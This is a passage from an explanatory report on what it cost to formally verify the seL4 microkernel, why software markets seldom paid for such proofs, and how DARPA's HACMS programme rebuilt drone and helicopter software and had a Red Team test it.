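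Klein concedes that the comparison with the Common Criteria is "not entirely fair", because the scheme mostly concerns security properties and verification is only one part of certification. He replies that proving a particular security property is no harder than proving functional correctness, and that verification costs more than any other part of certification. His reply has some merit. Even EAL7 requires no formal proof connecting the design to the code, so the seL4 proof offers stronger evidence on that point. But the $3.5 million did not pay for a certificate, so a customer whose regulator requires one would also have to pay for the evaluation.

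The $1,000 figure is also uncertain. Heiser traces a figure of that size to Green Hills, the developer of the INTEGRITY kernel, which had estimated the full cost of its own high-assurance kernel about ten years earlier. In 2009 the NICTA team printed $10,000 a line, which would have put the cost of certifying seL4 at $87 million. A footnote in the 2014 article corrects the figure, calling it an "embarrassing typo".

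The team has variously put the cost at about twice, two to three times, and five times that of ordinary software. The first figure compares the 8 person-years for a repeat with SLOCCount's estimate of 4. The second, from Heiser, uses Pistachio for comparison and leaves out the tools. The third appears to compare the full historical cost with SLOCCount's estimate, since 22.7 person-years divided by 4 is 5.7. The factor of five is the relevant one for a government deciding whether to fund the first proof of a new kind, because somebody has to pay for the tools.

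All these figures come from the people who made the kernel, and those in the white paper also come from a company that owned the kernel and planned to put it into products. The person-year figures are more trustworthy than the comparisons, because the team published them in detail and they changed little between publications.

### Why a larger program costs more per line

Evidence from seL4 suggests that a program twice as long costs about four times as much to verify, rather than twice as much, as a price per line would imply.

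In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein and colleagues combine three sets of measurements. The length of the code grew in proportion to the length of its specification. The effort grew in proportion to the length of the proof. But the length of a proof grew with the square of the size of the statement proved, where size means the number of separate definitions on which the statement depends. Write S for the size of the specification and E for the effort. Together the measurements suggest that

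E ≈ k × S²,

where k is a constant that depends on the kind of project. Since code and specification grow together, one can do rough sums in lines of code.

The proof of seL4's 8,700 lines took 11 person-years. A similar program of 17,400 lines would need 4 × 11 = 44 person-years, and one of 87,000 lines would need 100 × 11 = 1,100, so each line would cost ten times as much. The figure of $400 per line therefore applies to programs of about seL4's size, and multiplying it by the length of a much larger program would give far too low an estimate.

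A plausible explanation is that the team has to prove that every operation preserves every invariant. A kernel with 20 operations and 50 invariants has 1,000 combinations to check, and one with twice as many of each has 4,000. Many combinations are trivial, but their number still grows with the square of the kernel's size.

The same formula shows why it pays to divide a system into parts. If a program of size S splits into n equal parts that one can verify separately, the effort is

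n × k × (S/n)² = k × S²/n.

Verifying ten separate parts of 8,700 lines each would take 110 person-years, instead of 1,100 for the same code as a single piece. This saving is possible only if the parts depend on each other very little. A microkernel is hard to divide this way because its functions are densely interconnected. Klein expects application software to divide more easily.

Leaving most of the system out of the proof is better still. Klein describes a device that connects a terminal to one of two networks with different security classifications and must prevent information from passing between them. It contains several copies of Linux, each with about a million lines of code. By the square rule, verifying a single copy would take about 145,000 person-years. But seL4 can confine the Linux copies, so outside the kernel the designers have to trust only a manager program of about 2,000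 lines, which would take roughly 0.6 person-years to verify by the same rule.

The rule is only a rough guide. The square relationship was much weaker until the researchers removed details from each statement that its proof never used. The constant k also varied widely between projects. A separate study of the whole Isabelle archive found a good fit in only about 50 of some 200 entries, although those were mostly about software. Klein and colleagues say they do not yet have a model for predicting costs.

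The proof effort for two changes to seL4 differed widely from what the square rule predicts. The first change added interrupts, page tables and address spaces, and enlarged the Haskell prototype by 37%. The rule predicts 88% more proof effort (1.37² − 1 = 0.88), but the extra work took 1.5 to 2 person-years, about 32% of the time spent until then. Part of that earlier time had presumably gone into learning the method. The second change introduced reply capabilities, which are single-use permissions to answer a message. It affected less than 5% of the code, for which the rule predicts at most about 10% more effort. It took a whole person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort, because it broke assumptions about capabilities throughout the kernel. A small, self-contained addition, such as a new call that bundles several existing ones, took a day to build and about a week to verify.

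Heiser reports that proving two functions of BilbyFS, a file system his group wrote in a language designed for verification, took 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, against 1.4 for seL4. He attributes the lower effort to the language and to the file system's more modular design, but warns against reading too much into such small pieces of code. If effort grows with the square of size, small pieces will take less effort per line whatever language they are written in.

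### Australian money for the kernel

The 2014 article credits the Australian government with funding NICTA through the Department of Broadband, Communications and the Digital Economy and the Australian Research Council. The money came from a programme for centres of excellence in information and communications technology. The team's main papers from 2009 and 2010 credit the same sources, and none of the three names a military funder.

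This is good evidence that civil research money paid for the original proof of functional correctness, but weaker evidence that it paid for the later security and binary proofs. The credit describes NICTA's funding as an institution, so it doesn't rule out smaller grants, including military ones, for particular pieces of work after 2009.

### DARPA's money for HACMS

DARPA's spending plans appear in the documents that justify its annual budget requests. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2012) has an entry for HACMS, previously called Assured Mobile Platform, and the 2013 exhibit updates it. The contractors started work in August 2012, shortly before US fiscal 2012 ended on 30 September.

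| Fiscal year | Budget of February 2012 | Budget of April 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $8.250 million (planned) | $8.250 million |
| 2013 | $17.000 million (requested) | $16.064 million (not final) |
| 2014 | No figure | $23.117 million (requested) |

The later budget gives a total of $47.4 million for the three years. Only the 2012 figure covers a year that had already ended, so the total is what DARPA intended to spend, and actual spending may have differed. The programme continued until April 2017.

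Totals for HACMS also depend on which work is counted as part of it. By April 2013 DARPA had moved part of the programme into a separate one, called VET, which looked for hidden malicious functions in commercial devices. VET had $7.0 million for 2013 and a request of $17.0 million for 2014, none of which appears in the table. DARPA was also funding operating-system verification through its CRASH programme, which had $29 million in 2012. DARPA planned to produce a formally verified kernel under CRASH in 2013, but reduced this to kernel modules in the following year's budget.

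Even with the narrower boundary, the first three years of HACMS were to cost roughly eight to fifteen times as much as designing seL4 and proving it correct, depending on which of the team's cost figures one uses. But the HACMS money was for different work. DARPA's plans for 2013 and 2014 included security assessments of the vehicles before and after the changes, core parts of a high-assurance operating system, verified control software, and tools to generate device drivers automatically. The budget entries do not divide the money among contractors, so they do not show how much was for work on seL4. They do suggest that a government following this example should expect the original proof to be a small part of the total cost.

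## Why did the software market not pay for it?

Software buyers seldom paid extra for a proof, even when they could see from a government rating which products had one. Software makers often lost more by releasing late than by releasing with bugs, because their customers bore most of the damage from bugs. A company that paid for the first proof of a working kernel could expect to earn only part of what the proof was worth to everyone who might use it. The histories of Digital Equipment and Open Kernel Labs give some idea of how much each cause mattered.

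### Can buyers recognise good software?

In 2001 the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, blamed insecure software at least as much on bad incentives as on weak technology. One of his explanations comes from the economist George Akerlof, who described a market for used cars in 1970. In Anderson's version there are 100 good cars, worth $3,000 each, and 100 bad ones ("lemons"), worth $1,000 each. The sellers know which cars are which, but the buyers do not. A buyer with an even chance of getting either kind will pay at most

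½ × $3,000 + ½ × $1,000 = $2,000.

Nobody will sell a good car at that price, so only lemons come onto the market. Once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000. The good cars stay unsold, although buyers would have paid $3,000 for a car they knew to be good.

The same thing can happen with software if a customer cannot tell a kernel with three serious bugs from one with 300. The more careful company then cannot charge for its extra work, so it has little reason to do it.

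The blog post *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) objects that sellers of security products know no more about their products' quality than buyers do. That is plausible for ordinary software, whose makers cannot count the bugs they have missed. But it makes little practical difference, because buyers still have no reason to pay more for one product than another.

A proof should help both the maker, who learns something definite about the program, and the customer, who can have a machine recheck the proof. If ignorance were the main obstacle, verified software should have sold well.

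A US government scheme came close to testing this. In 1983 the Department of Defense published the Orange Book, a set of criteria for rating the security of computer systems, and government evaluators then examined commercial products and assigned them to classes. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner 2015) counts 76 evaluations completed from 1984 to 1998, with some products evaluated several times.

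| Class | What it added | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| C1 and C2 | Access controls that users set at their own discretion | 33 |
| B1 | Labels for classified information, with compulsory rules | 28 |
| B2 and B3 | A formal model of security; at B3, a convincing argument that the specification fits it | 11 |
| A1 | A formal proof that the specification fits the model | 4 |

Even A1 required no proof about the code. But the main difference between the two classes was that A1 required proof where B3 accepted argument, so the difference in their sales roughly shows how much buyers valued a proof.

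Honeywell's SCOMP system was the first to reach A1, in 1985. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) reports that the original version sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. Before reworking it for newer hardware, Honeywell asked its marketing staff how much larger the market would be with an A1 rating than with B3. They estimated 5% at best, and the company decided to do no more formal work and to aim for B3.

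This was one company's forecast, but it fits poorly with the lemons explanation. These buyers had a trustworthy label from evaluators who worked for the government, not the seller, yet few would pay for the top grade.

Later labels deserved less trust. Anderson points out that under the European scheme and then the Common Criteria, the seller chose and paid the evaluator, which encouraged sellers to look for the one who would ask the fewest questions. Lipner adds that by the late 1990s evaluated products were holding up no better under attack than others, so buyers who ignored those labels may have been well informed.

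### Digital's VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment, then one of the largest American computer makers, also aimed for A1, with a security kernel for its VAX computers. The idea dates from 1981, and a research prototype was running by 1984. Full field tests began only in late 1989, and Digital cancelled the product in 1990.

MacKenzie and Pottinger quote Steven Lipner, the manager responsible, who judged that cancelling was better business than selling an unprofitable product. By then the intended VAX hardware was slower and more expensive than newer models. To save time, the developers had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way to connect computers in an office, and potential customers complained. The kernel was also built for time-sharing, in which many people use one central computer, but customers were moving to individual workstations. Export controls would probably have hindered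 sales even to close NATO allies. Digital had plans to solve these problems but did not believe the market would ever repay the cost.

Lipner is the main source for this account and made the decision himself, and some of his colleagues thought there were enough potential users. The small number of high-class evaluations supports his view that there were too few. Interest in the design outlasted the product. More than twenty years later, Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko were still drawing lessons from its access control and layered structure in *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (2012).

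The proof was also unfinished. The kernel had almost 50,000 executable statements, and its formal specification would have run to over 12,000 lines. The kernel was several times the size of seL4, which was very large for the verification methods of the 1980s.

Other A1 projects were also late. Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military network, took from 1984 to 1991 to earn its rating, including five years of evaluation. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle in which secure products arrived late and expensive, so buyers chose cheaper and more modern ones, and low sales raised the price of the secure products further.

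Many of the intended buyers were government agencies. Their requests for proposals often implied strict security requirements, which officials later relaxed or waived. So this was a failure of public purchasing as much as of private demand.

The US Air Force is an even clearer example. In 1972 an expert panel estimated that the lack of secure shared computers was costing the Air Force $100 million a year, and proposed an $8 million research programme. Project Guardian, the main attempt to build such a system, never had full support from Air Force headquarters, and its funding collapsed in 1976. Lipner reports that some senior executives believed industry would solve any problem worth solving. The panel had an interest in a high estimate, but even if the true loss was a tenth of its estimate, the research would have cost less than one year's losses.

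One purchasing rule did seem to work. A 1987 policy, with the slogan "C2 by '92", required agencies that processed national security information to use systems in class C2, which required no proof. The number of C2 evaluations rose markedly, but Lipner thinks the policy worked largely because most companies were having their standard products evaluated at C2 anyway.

### Why being early pays

Anderson explains more generally why companies rush software. Many computer products become more valuable as more people use them, because other companies then write programs for them. Customers who have invested in those programs find it expensive to switch. An early product can therefore win most of the market and keep it. Anderson describes the resulting attitude as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and considers it perfectly rational in such markets.

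Strict security also makes work harder for the outside programmers whom a new platform needs to attract. Anderson gives the example of Windows NT, whose access controls most applications sidestepped by running with administrator privileges.

This explains much about office software. It fits the VAX kernel less well, because no rival had locked in Digital's customers. Digital had the simpler problem that its system, after eight years of development and testing, was still designed for the computers of the early 1980s.

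### Who bears the damage?

A company has little reason to prevent damage that other people pay for. Anderson's best evidence comes from cash machines. When a customer disputed a withdrawal in America, the bank had to prove the customer wrong, whereas in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively.

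The countries no doubt differed in other ways, but their technology was much the same, so the comparison suggests that legal responsibility can matter more than the size of the security budget.

Software makers have usually been closer to the British banks, because their licences disclaim responsibility for most losses. Some of the damage also falls on people who never chose the product. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian, who observed that people might spend $100 to protect their own computer but hardly $1 to stop intruders from using it to attack Amazon.

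Makers of physical products sometimes pay for insecure software. In 2015 two researchers took control of a Jeep Cherokee over its mobile connection while a reporter was driving it on a highway, and the demonstration led to a recall of 1.4 million vehicles. Fisher and colleagues note that it revealed no fundamentally new weakness. The industry could have acted on the remote attacks of 2011, but it faced a large bill only after a public demonstration on a named model.

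### A proof worth more than it costs

A proof can be a good investment for an industry and a bad one for every firm in it. Suppose a proof costs $3.5 million, roughly what the team's figures imply for seL4, and that each of 20 firms would save $500,000 by using it. (The savings are invented for the example.) Together the firms would save

20 × $0.5 million = $10 million,

so the proof is worth $6.5 million more than it costs. A firm that paid for it alone would lose $3 million.

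| Who pays | Gain to those who pay | Gain to the others | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| One firm | −$3.0 million | $9.5 million | $6.5 million |
| Eight firms, equally | $0.5 million | $6.0 million | $6.5 million |
| All 20 firms, equally | $6.5 million | None left out | $6.5 million |

Eight firms could split the cost and still profit, but each would gain only $62,500, while each of the 12 that stayed out would gain $500,000. Every firm would therefore prefer to let others pay. If they all wait, nobody pays, which is the outcome in the first row of the table.

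A company could recover its costs by owning the proved software and selling licences. At $300,000 each, 20 licences would bring in $6 million and leave a profit of $2.5 million. But if another 30 small firms would each save only $100,000 by using the software, they would not pay $300,000 for it. That would forgo $3 million of benefit, although supplying those firms would cost almost nothing.

The risk of failure is a bigger obstacle. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, and failure brings in nothing, the expected profit in millions of dollars is

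6p − 3.5,

which is positive only if p is above 58%. After the unfinished attempts of earlier decades, an investor in 2004 would have had good reason to doubt odds like that. Success would also have helped competitors. As Heiser argues in *Giving it away?* (2012), once people know that such a proof is possible, they can work out how to do it themselves.

The model includes only savings to firms. Drivers and patients would also benefit from fewer faults, which raises the value of the proof to society without giving any firm another reason to pay for it.

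### Open Kernel Labs

NICTA tried a commercial solution through a spin-off, Open Kernel Labs (OK Labs). The company grew out of work for Qualcomm, the American phone-chip maker, on an older, unverified L4 kernel.

According to Heiser (2014), in *OK Labs Story (1)*, Qualcomm wanted protection between the parts of its phone software, which had grown to millions of lines without any and become very hard to debug. It also needed to run Linux for one customer, Motorola, while keeping Linux's open-source code legally separate from Qualcomm's own code. L4 could do both on the right processors, and a clever use of the hardware made Linux run faster on top of L4 than by itself. Nobody, including the NICTA team, claimed that the kernel was ready for production.

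Qualcomm paid for things its engineers could see and measure, and it was in a hurry. The consulting contract dates from September 2004, and by about February 2005 the company had decided to put L4 into production. The first phones went on sale in Japan in the second half of 2006. The seL4 proof was not finished until three years later, so Qualcomm had no verified kernel to buy or reject.

A company of Qualcomm's size had stronger reasons than cost not to commission a proof. Nobody in 2005 knew whether one was possible, and Qualcomm needed a kernel within months. Heiser estimated in 2012 that the Qualcomm work had put NICTA's technology into over 1.5 billion devices. Spread over that many, $3.5 million comes to less than a quarter of a cent per device.

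OK Labs started in 2006 with rights to seL4 as well. Heiser's *OK Labs Story (2)* (2014) says that NICTA transferred its existing L4 work, most of it already open source, and granted exclusive licences for what was still under development, "seL4 and its formal verification". OK Labs could buy the rights outright once it reached certain investment milestones, and NICTA received shares in return. Taxpayers thus carried the risk that the proof would fail, while a private company held the right to sell the result. In principle, this removed the main obstacle in the model.

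seL4 did not sell well. NICTA and OK Labs released its specification and ready-to-run copies in February 2011 (Heiser, 2011), but OK Labs' main product was the OKL4 Microvisor, a separate kernel that its engineers had written from scratch. The Microvisor had no proof of correctness, and OK Labs licensed it for royalties. General Dynamics bought OK Labs in August 2012 after announcing that it would expand the engineering work in Australia, but Heiser (2014), in *RIP Open Kernel Labs, Welcome Cog Systems*, reports that it closed the Sydney office in February 2014. The core engineers founded Cog Systems, which continued to sell the Microvisor under a reseller licence.

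Customers may have wanted a verified kernel even though the market did not pay for it. Heiser wrote in 2012 that turning seL4 into a product would take a big investment, and General Dynamics had owned OK Labs for less than two years when the kernel became open source. Until then, Heiser wrote in *seL4 is free*, the kernel's proprietary licence had left it "locked up and basically inaccessible". The model predicts this kind of loss.

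iTnews' *NICTA open sources seL4 secure OS* reports that the stated reason for the release was to encourage international use, and that General Dynamics was considering the kernel for drones. The company may also have had a commercial motive, since it describes a business that combines its software with paid engineering services, and a free kernel could bring in customers for those services. *seL4 in Australia* (Heiser, Klein and Andronick, 2020) says the release led developers to design seL4 into a number of security- and safety-critical systems, including the HACMS vehicles, so part of the early demand was publicly funded.

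### Companies that did pay

Some companies have found formal verification worth paying for without a subsidy. In 1994 users discovered that Intel's Pentium processor divided some numbers incorrectly. Intel offered to replace the chips and took a charge of $475 million, more than a hundred times the cost of the seL4 proof. It then made formal verification a regular part of checking its arithmetic circuits. Its engineers later replaced conventional coverage testing with proof for the part of the Core i7 processor that executes instructions.

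Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power, adopted model checking, in which a program automatically explores the states a design can reach, after its developers found testing inadequate for subtle design errors. Fisher and colleagues explain that events engineers think of as one in a million happen every second in a system of that size. Amazon's use of model checking is evidence of demand for formal methods in general, but weaker evidence of demand for proofs like seL4's, because model checking a design takes much less work than proving code correct.

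Microsoft's research division worked with Carnegie Mellon University and Inria, a French public research institute, to produce cryptographic code with proofs of correctness. The partners released the code as open source, and Mozilla put some of it into the Firefox browser. Microsoft had paid for something its competitors could use, which may be rational for a firm if its own benefit is large enough.

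*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* mentions that CompCert, a verified compiler, is a commercial product. Researchers at Inria developed it, and a German company, AbsInt, sells licences for commercial use. Customers in safety-critical industries can use the proof as part of their case to a regulator. CompCert shows that people will buy a verified product, but because public research came first here too, it is weaker evidence about whether investors would have funded the original proof.

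Intel, Amazon and Microsoft are each large enough that their own savings could exceed the whole cost of verification. Intel cannot easily repair a circuit after selling it, and Amazon suffers directly when its own service fails. They also verified things with a fairly clear right answer, such as the result of a division or the output of a published cipher. The seL4 team had to write its own definition of correct behaviour for an operating-system kernel, and the benefits are spread over many companies that build quite different products.

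### Would liability change the calculation?

If makers had to pay for the damage their bugs cause, a proof would save them more money. When seL4 became open source, a post on Heiser's blog, *seL4 is finally free! Can you afford not to use it?* (2014), argued that courts might one day consider makers of critical systems negligent for not using it. Negligence generally means a failure to take reasonable care, and a free verified kernel makes it harder for a maker to argue that better protection was unavailable. But a court would still have to accept that the cost of adopting the kernel, including moving existing software onto it, was reasonable.

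Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, a person who suffers injury, damage to private property or loss of private data because of a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the maker was negligent. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product, whether it comes inside a device or over the internet. Courts must take safety-related cybersecurity requirements into account when they decide whether a product is defective. A maker can also be liable for failing to supply security updates needed to keep the product safe.

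Free software developed outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a product it sells is still responsible for defects in the software. A drone maker that uses an open-source kernel would therefore be responsible for the kernel's defects, which gives it some reason to prefer a kernel with a proof, or to help pay for one.

The directive also lets makers escape liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, though member states can decide otherwise. Formal verification could weaken that defence, since a claimant might argue that an attempted proof would have exposed the bug. The effect on spending will be limited, because businesses cannot claim under the directive for their own losses, which make up much of the damage from hacking.

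The Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, regulates what companies may sell in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. The main duties begin on 11 December 2027, when products must reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities and manufacturers must deal with new ones throughout a support period, normally at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

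Because the requirement covers only known flaws, a company can meet it by testing its product and fixing what it finds, without proving that nothing else is wrong. The act also excludes products made exclusively for defence, along with most cars, certified aircraft equipment and medical devices, which have their own rules. These are some of the main fields where seL4's developers have looked for users.

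## What did HACMS build, and did it withstand attack?

Through HACMS, DARPA funded verified software before the market demanded it, and got vehicles that were much harder to attack. The hackers it hired never got past seL4's isolation and found no memory errors in the verified components. But they found critical weaknesses in the finished vehicles' communications, much of which DARPA had left out of the programme's scope.

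### Paired vehicles and a Red Team

Each HACMS team worked on an open research vehicle and a restricted one. Fisher and colleagues explain that every researcher in the programme could study the open vehicle, but only those with ties to the restricted vehicle's owner could access the restricted one. The air team's open vehicle was the SMACCMcopter, a hobbyist's quadcopter with new software. Its restricted vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. The researchers tried their techniques on the quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the helicopter. Trustworthy Systems says the air team's project cost $18 million over four and a half years.

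Kathleen Fisher, who started the programme, told AFCEA, an association for military electronics, that the goal was to replace more of the software in each of the three 18-month phases. The developers had to hand over working vehicles at the end of each phase. The Red Team then checked how hard the vehicles were to break into and whether they still did their job, because a drone that ignores its radio is safe from radio attacks but unusable.

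Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017) is the Red Team's final report. Draper, an engineering non-profit, led the team. Assured Information Security, which tests systems for the US government, carried out most of the attacks, and Oxford University contributed a tool for checking designs mathematically. The testers read the documentation, watched a vehicle in normal use and took its software apart. They also guessed where the designers had run short of time or resources, and looked for weaknesses there.

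The red team attacked the original vehicles to get a baseline, then attacked the rebuilt ones after every phase. They gave their findings to the developers, who fixed many of the flaws before the next round. This made the vehicles more secure, but it also means the final result came partly from several rounds of ordinary bug-finding and fixing.

Under the rules of the contest, the attackers knew everything about the design and had all the source code, so the developers could not rely on secrecy. But the attackers had no physical access to the vehicles, and everyone assumed that the hardware worked correctly. Fisher and colleagues justify the focus on remote attacks on the grounds that one person can attack many vehicles at once over a wide area.

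### How the air team built its software

*A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, describes the air team's method. The team began with two assumptions. An authorised user may order a military drone to do anything, including crash, so the software should not override genuine commands. An attacker can always jam the radio or flood it with messages, so nobody can guarantee that a genuine command will arrive. The team therefore required the drone to carry out only well-formed commands from its ground station, and to follow a set routine if the link failed.

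The next step was to model the whole system in AADL, a language for describing a system's components, how they connect and which processor runs each one. The model does not contain the components' code. A tool called AGREE checks the model using contracts, which state what each component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return.

Take a simplified drone in which a radio message passes through a decryption component to a sender, which forwards it to the flight computer. The system as a whole should guarantee G, that the flight computer receives only commands from the ground station. Suppose the decryption component guarantees G₁, that it passes on only messages from the ground station, and the sender guarantees G₂, that it forwards only what it receives. AGREE has to prove that

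G₁ ∧ G₂ ⟹ G,

and that each component's assumptions hold in this arrangement. Here the proof succeeds, because the sender receives messages only from the decryption component. If a designer later connects the camera to the sender as well, the proof fails, and AGREE produces a sequence of events in which a command from the camera reaches the flight computer.

AGREE can handle large systems because it analyses one level of the design at a time. It assumes that the lowest-level components meet their contracts, so someone has to show by other means, such as model checking or testing, that the code does meet them. On the helicopter, the team used AGREE to check its implementation of a protocol that lets several ground stations share control of a drone. For example, if a station has permission only to point the camera, the drone must reject its commands to change the route.

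For claims that are hard to state as contracts, the team used a second tool, Resolute, which builds an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe or secure. For example, the claim that the drone executes only unmodified commands from the ground station requires that the encryption is sound and that every command passes through decryption before the drone acts on it. Resolute can check the second requirement by following the connections in the model, but evidence for the first must come from elsewhere. When the model changes, Resolute rebuilds the argument.

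Galois designed a programming language called Ivory for writing the components. Most software for small embedded computers is in C, which lets a program write outside the memory set aside for its data. If a C program reserves 16 bytes for a message and copies in 20, the last four overwrite whatever is stored next, and attackers have long used such overflows to take control of machines. Ivory prevents these overflows. Its arrays have a fixed length, it has no pointer arithmetic or null pointers, and programs cannot request new memory while they run. The Ivory compiler produces C code that is free of these errors.

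Ivory's rules guarantee much less than functional correctness. They prevent a navigation routine from corrupting memory, but the routine can still steer the vehicle left when it should go right.

Each aircraft had two computers. The flight computer read the sensors and kept the aircraft stable. The mission computer communicated with the ground station and ran extras such as the camera. The team put seL4 on the mission computer to enforce the separation between components specified in the model. The SMACCMcopter's flight computer ran eChronos, a much smaller operating system that the NICTA group wrote for simple processors without memory protection.

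Finally, a tool called Trusted Build generated the finished system from the AADL model. It produced the operating system's configuration, the schedule, and the code that carries messages between components. Without such a tool, a programmer could have mistakenly added a connection that was not in the verified model.

### What happens to a forged command

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes the SMACCMcopter's mission computer in enough detail to trace an attack through it, such as one in which an attacker transmits a forged order to fly to a nearby field.

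1. The radio component receives the message. It handles only raw, encrypted data and has no access to the keys.
2. The radio component passes the message to the cryptography component, which checks whether it comes from the ground station. The attacker does not have the key, so the check fails and the component discards the message.
3. The component that controls the link to the flight computer receives nothing, because it accepts commands only from the cryptography component.
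4. The flight computer carries on with the last genuine command.

The attacker might instead send a malformed message to try to overflow the cryptography component's memory. Ivory's rules are meant to prevent this. Taking over the radio component would not help the attacker much either, because that component can only pass messages on for checking.

The remaining route is through the camera software, which runs on an ordinary copy of Linux. Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* describes a video of this attack on a quadcopter with conventional software. The hackers got in through an unpatched flaw in the camera, overwrote the encryption keys and flew the drone to their own base. On the SMACCMcopter, the same flaw would give them control of the camera and Linux, but seL4 would stop Linux from reaching the memory that holds the keys.

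All of this depends on the cryptography component. The article assumes, without claiming a proof, that the component's cryptography is strong and correctly implemented. An attacker who cannot forge a message may still record a genuine one and resend it later, which is called a replay attack. Draper Laboratory reports that the Red Team found one in an early version of the quadcopter's communication software. Ivory could not have prevented it, because replaying a message does not break any rules about memory.

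### What stayed unverified

DARPA says the HACMS developers rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code "with formal methods", a term that covers very different levels of assurance.

| Part | Reason to trust it | What nobody had proved |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Proof of functional correctness | The security theorems for the version that hosts Linux |
| Components in Ivory | Memory safety | For most of them, that they do the right thing |
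| Trusted Build | Proofs about messages between seL4 components | Most of the tool |
| eChronos (quadcopter) | Model checking of some properties of its code | Isolation between tasks |
| VxWorks (helicopter) | Established commercial product, behind the mission computer | Any of its code |
| Linux and the camera software | None | Everything |

The helicopter's flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system, because no other system suited its hardware. Cofer and colleagues call this "not optimal" but acceptable, because the flight computer communicates with the outside world only through the mission computer. That reasoning is reasonable for attacks that start outside, but the isolation does not protect against a fault in VxWorks itself or a harmful command that the mission computer has accepted as genuine.

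DARPA's claim that attackers in the camera's partition were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay there depends on what had been proved about seL4. The quadcopter's mission computer had a 32-bit Arm processor, and *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* says that the version of seL4 that hosts guest operating systems on such processors had only the proof of functional correctness. The helicopter's original mission software ran on an Intel-type processor, and the rebuilt version's reuse of the original Linux system suggests that it did too. If so, the helicopter's kernel had no finished proof when it flew in February 2017, because the first proof for 64-bit Intel processors came 17 months later.

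As far as the published record shows, the theorem DARPA described did not yet cover either aircraft. The isolation may well have been sound anyway, since the versions share much of their code and design.

There were also gaps between the proofs. According to the article on the helicopter, the connection between the kernel's theorems and the security analysis of the whole system "remains informal". The communication proofs covered one of several ways components can exchange data. The proof for the program that sets up the components' permissions at startup covered only a precise model of the program, not its code.

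### Retrofitting an old helicopter

By the end, almost all of the SMACCMcopter's software was new. Few owners of a working aircraft would pay for that, so the helicopter is the more useful example. Its mission software was a single program of 87,000 lines of C++ running on Linux, so an intruder in one part could reach all the others. Boeing's engineers rebuilt it gradually, which the programme's managers compared to strengthening an old building against earthquakes.

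They first moved the whole program, together with its copy of Linux, onto seL4 inside a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that can run an ordinary operating system. This added no security, since every part of the program could still reach every other part, but the later steps required it.

Next the engineers split the program. In the simplified version that the seL4 team published, the ground-station software and the camera software each ran in their own virtual machine, and a separate component managed the network connection they shared. This kept a fault in the camera software from spreading freely. The engineers had to keep the links between the parts few and narrow, because every link is a possible route for an attack. More partitions give stronger isolation, but they cost more to build and slow the system down.

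Then they replaced the most important parts with small components that run directly on seL4, without Linux. These included the communication and cryptography software, which they rewrote in Ivory. The camera software stayed in its virtual machine because it wasn't worth rewriting. The last step was to work out how much assurance the whole system had, given its architecture and the quality of each part.

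In the third phase the engineers also rewrote the outer loops of the flight control software in Ivory. They added a geofence, which overrides other commands if the helicopter is about to leave a permitted area. Fisher and colleagues say the geofence software was proved functionally correct.

Boeing's own engineers did most of this work with some help from the researchers, and this is some of the best evidence that the method is practical. Later projects have continued with the idea. Cofer (2022), in *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering*, lists "cyber retrofit" among the techniques of CASE, the DARPA programme that followed. The slides of *securing ros*, a more recent project to move common robot software onto seL4, report that the approach works for basic programs but needs more work to support cameras and other devices.

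### The tests on the aircraft

The table gives the main tests on the aircraft.

| Test | Aircraft | What the attackers had | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 2012–13 | Both, unmodified | Documents and source code | Six weeks | Took control of both |
| After Phase 1, around January 2014 | SMACCMcopter | Documents and source code | Six weeks | No break-in |
| After Phase 2, 2015 | Both | The same, then full control of Linux on board | Six weeks | No remote break-in and no escape from Linux |
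| Flight demonstrations, 2017 | Helicopter | An infected USB device and malicious camera software | During flights | No effect on safe flight |
| DEF CON, August 2021 | SMACCMcopter, unable to fly | Control of the camera software | During a convention | No takeover |

The baseline attacks were easy. The Red Team connected to the quadcopter in flight over its unencrypted radio link, told it to ignore its owner, crashed the owner's computer and flew the drone themselves. They compromised the helicopter within an hour through configuration and memory faults in components from other suppliers, and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere they liked. According to DARPA, Boeing's engineers had been confident that nobody could hack the helicopter.

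After Phase 1, the Red Team spent six weeks trying to disrupt the SMACCMcopter by radio and failed. A penetration tester at DARPA said it was probably "the most secure UAV on the planet". The drone had not yet regained all its original functions, and only about 80% of its satellite navigation worked.

The drone that withstood the first attack also had no seL4 on board. The NICTA group's timeline shows that the quadcopter got its seL4 mission computer for the August 2015 demonstration. In the first attack, the drone relied on authenticated messages and memory-safe code. Its developers had proved that it would discard any malformed or unauthenticated message, so the result was a success for formal methods in the broad sense, but not for the verified kernel.

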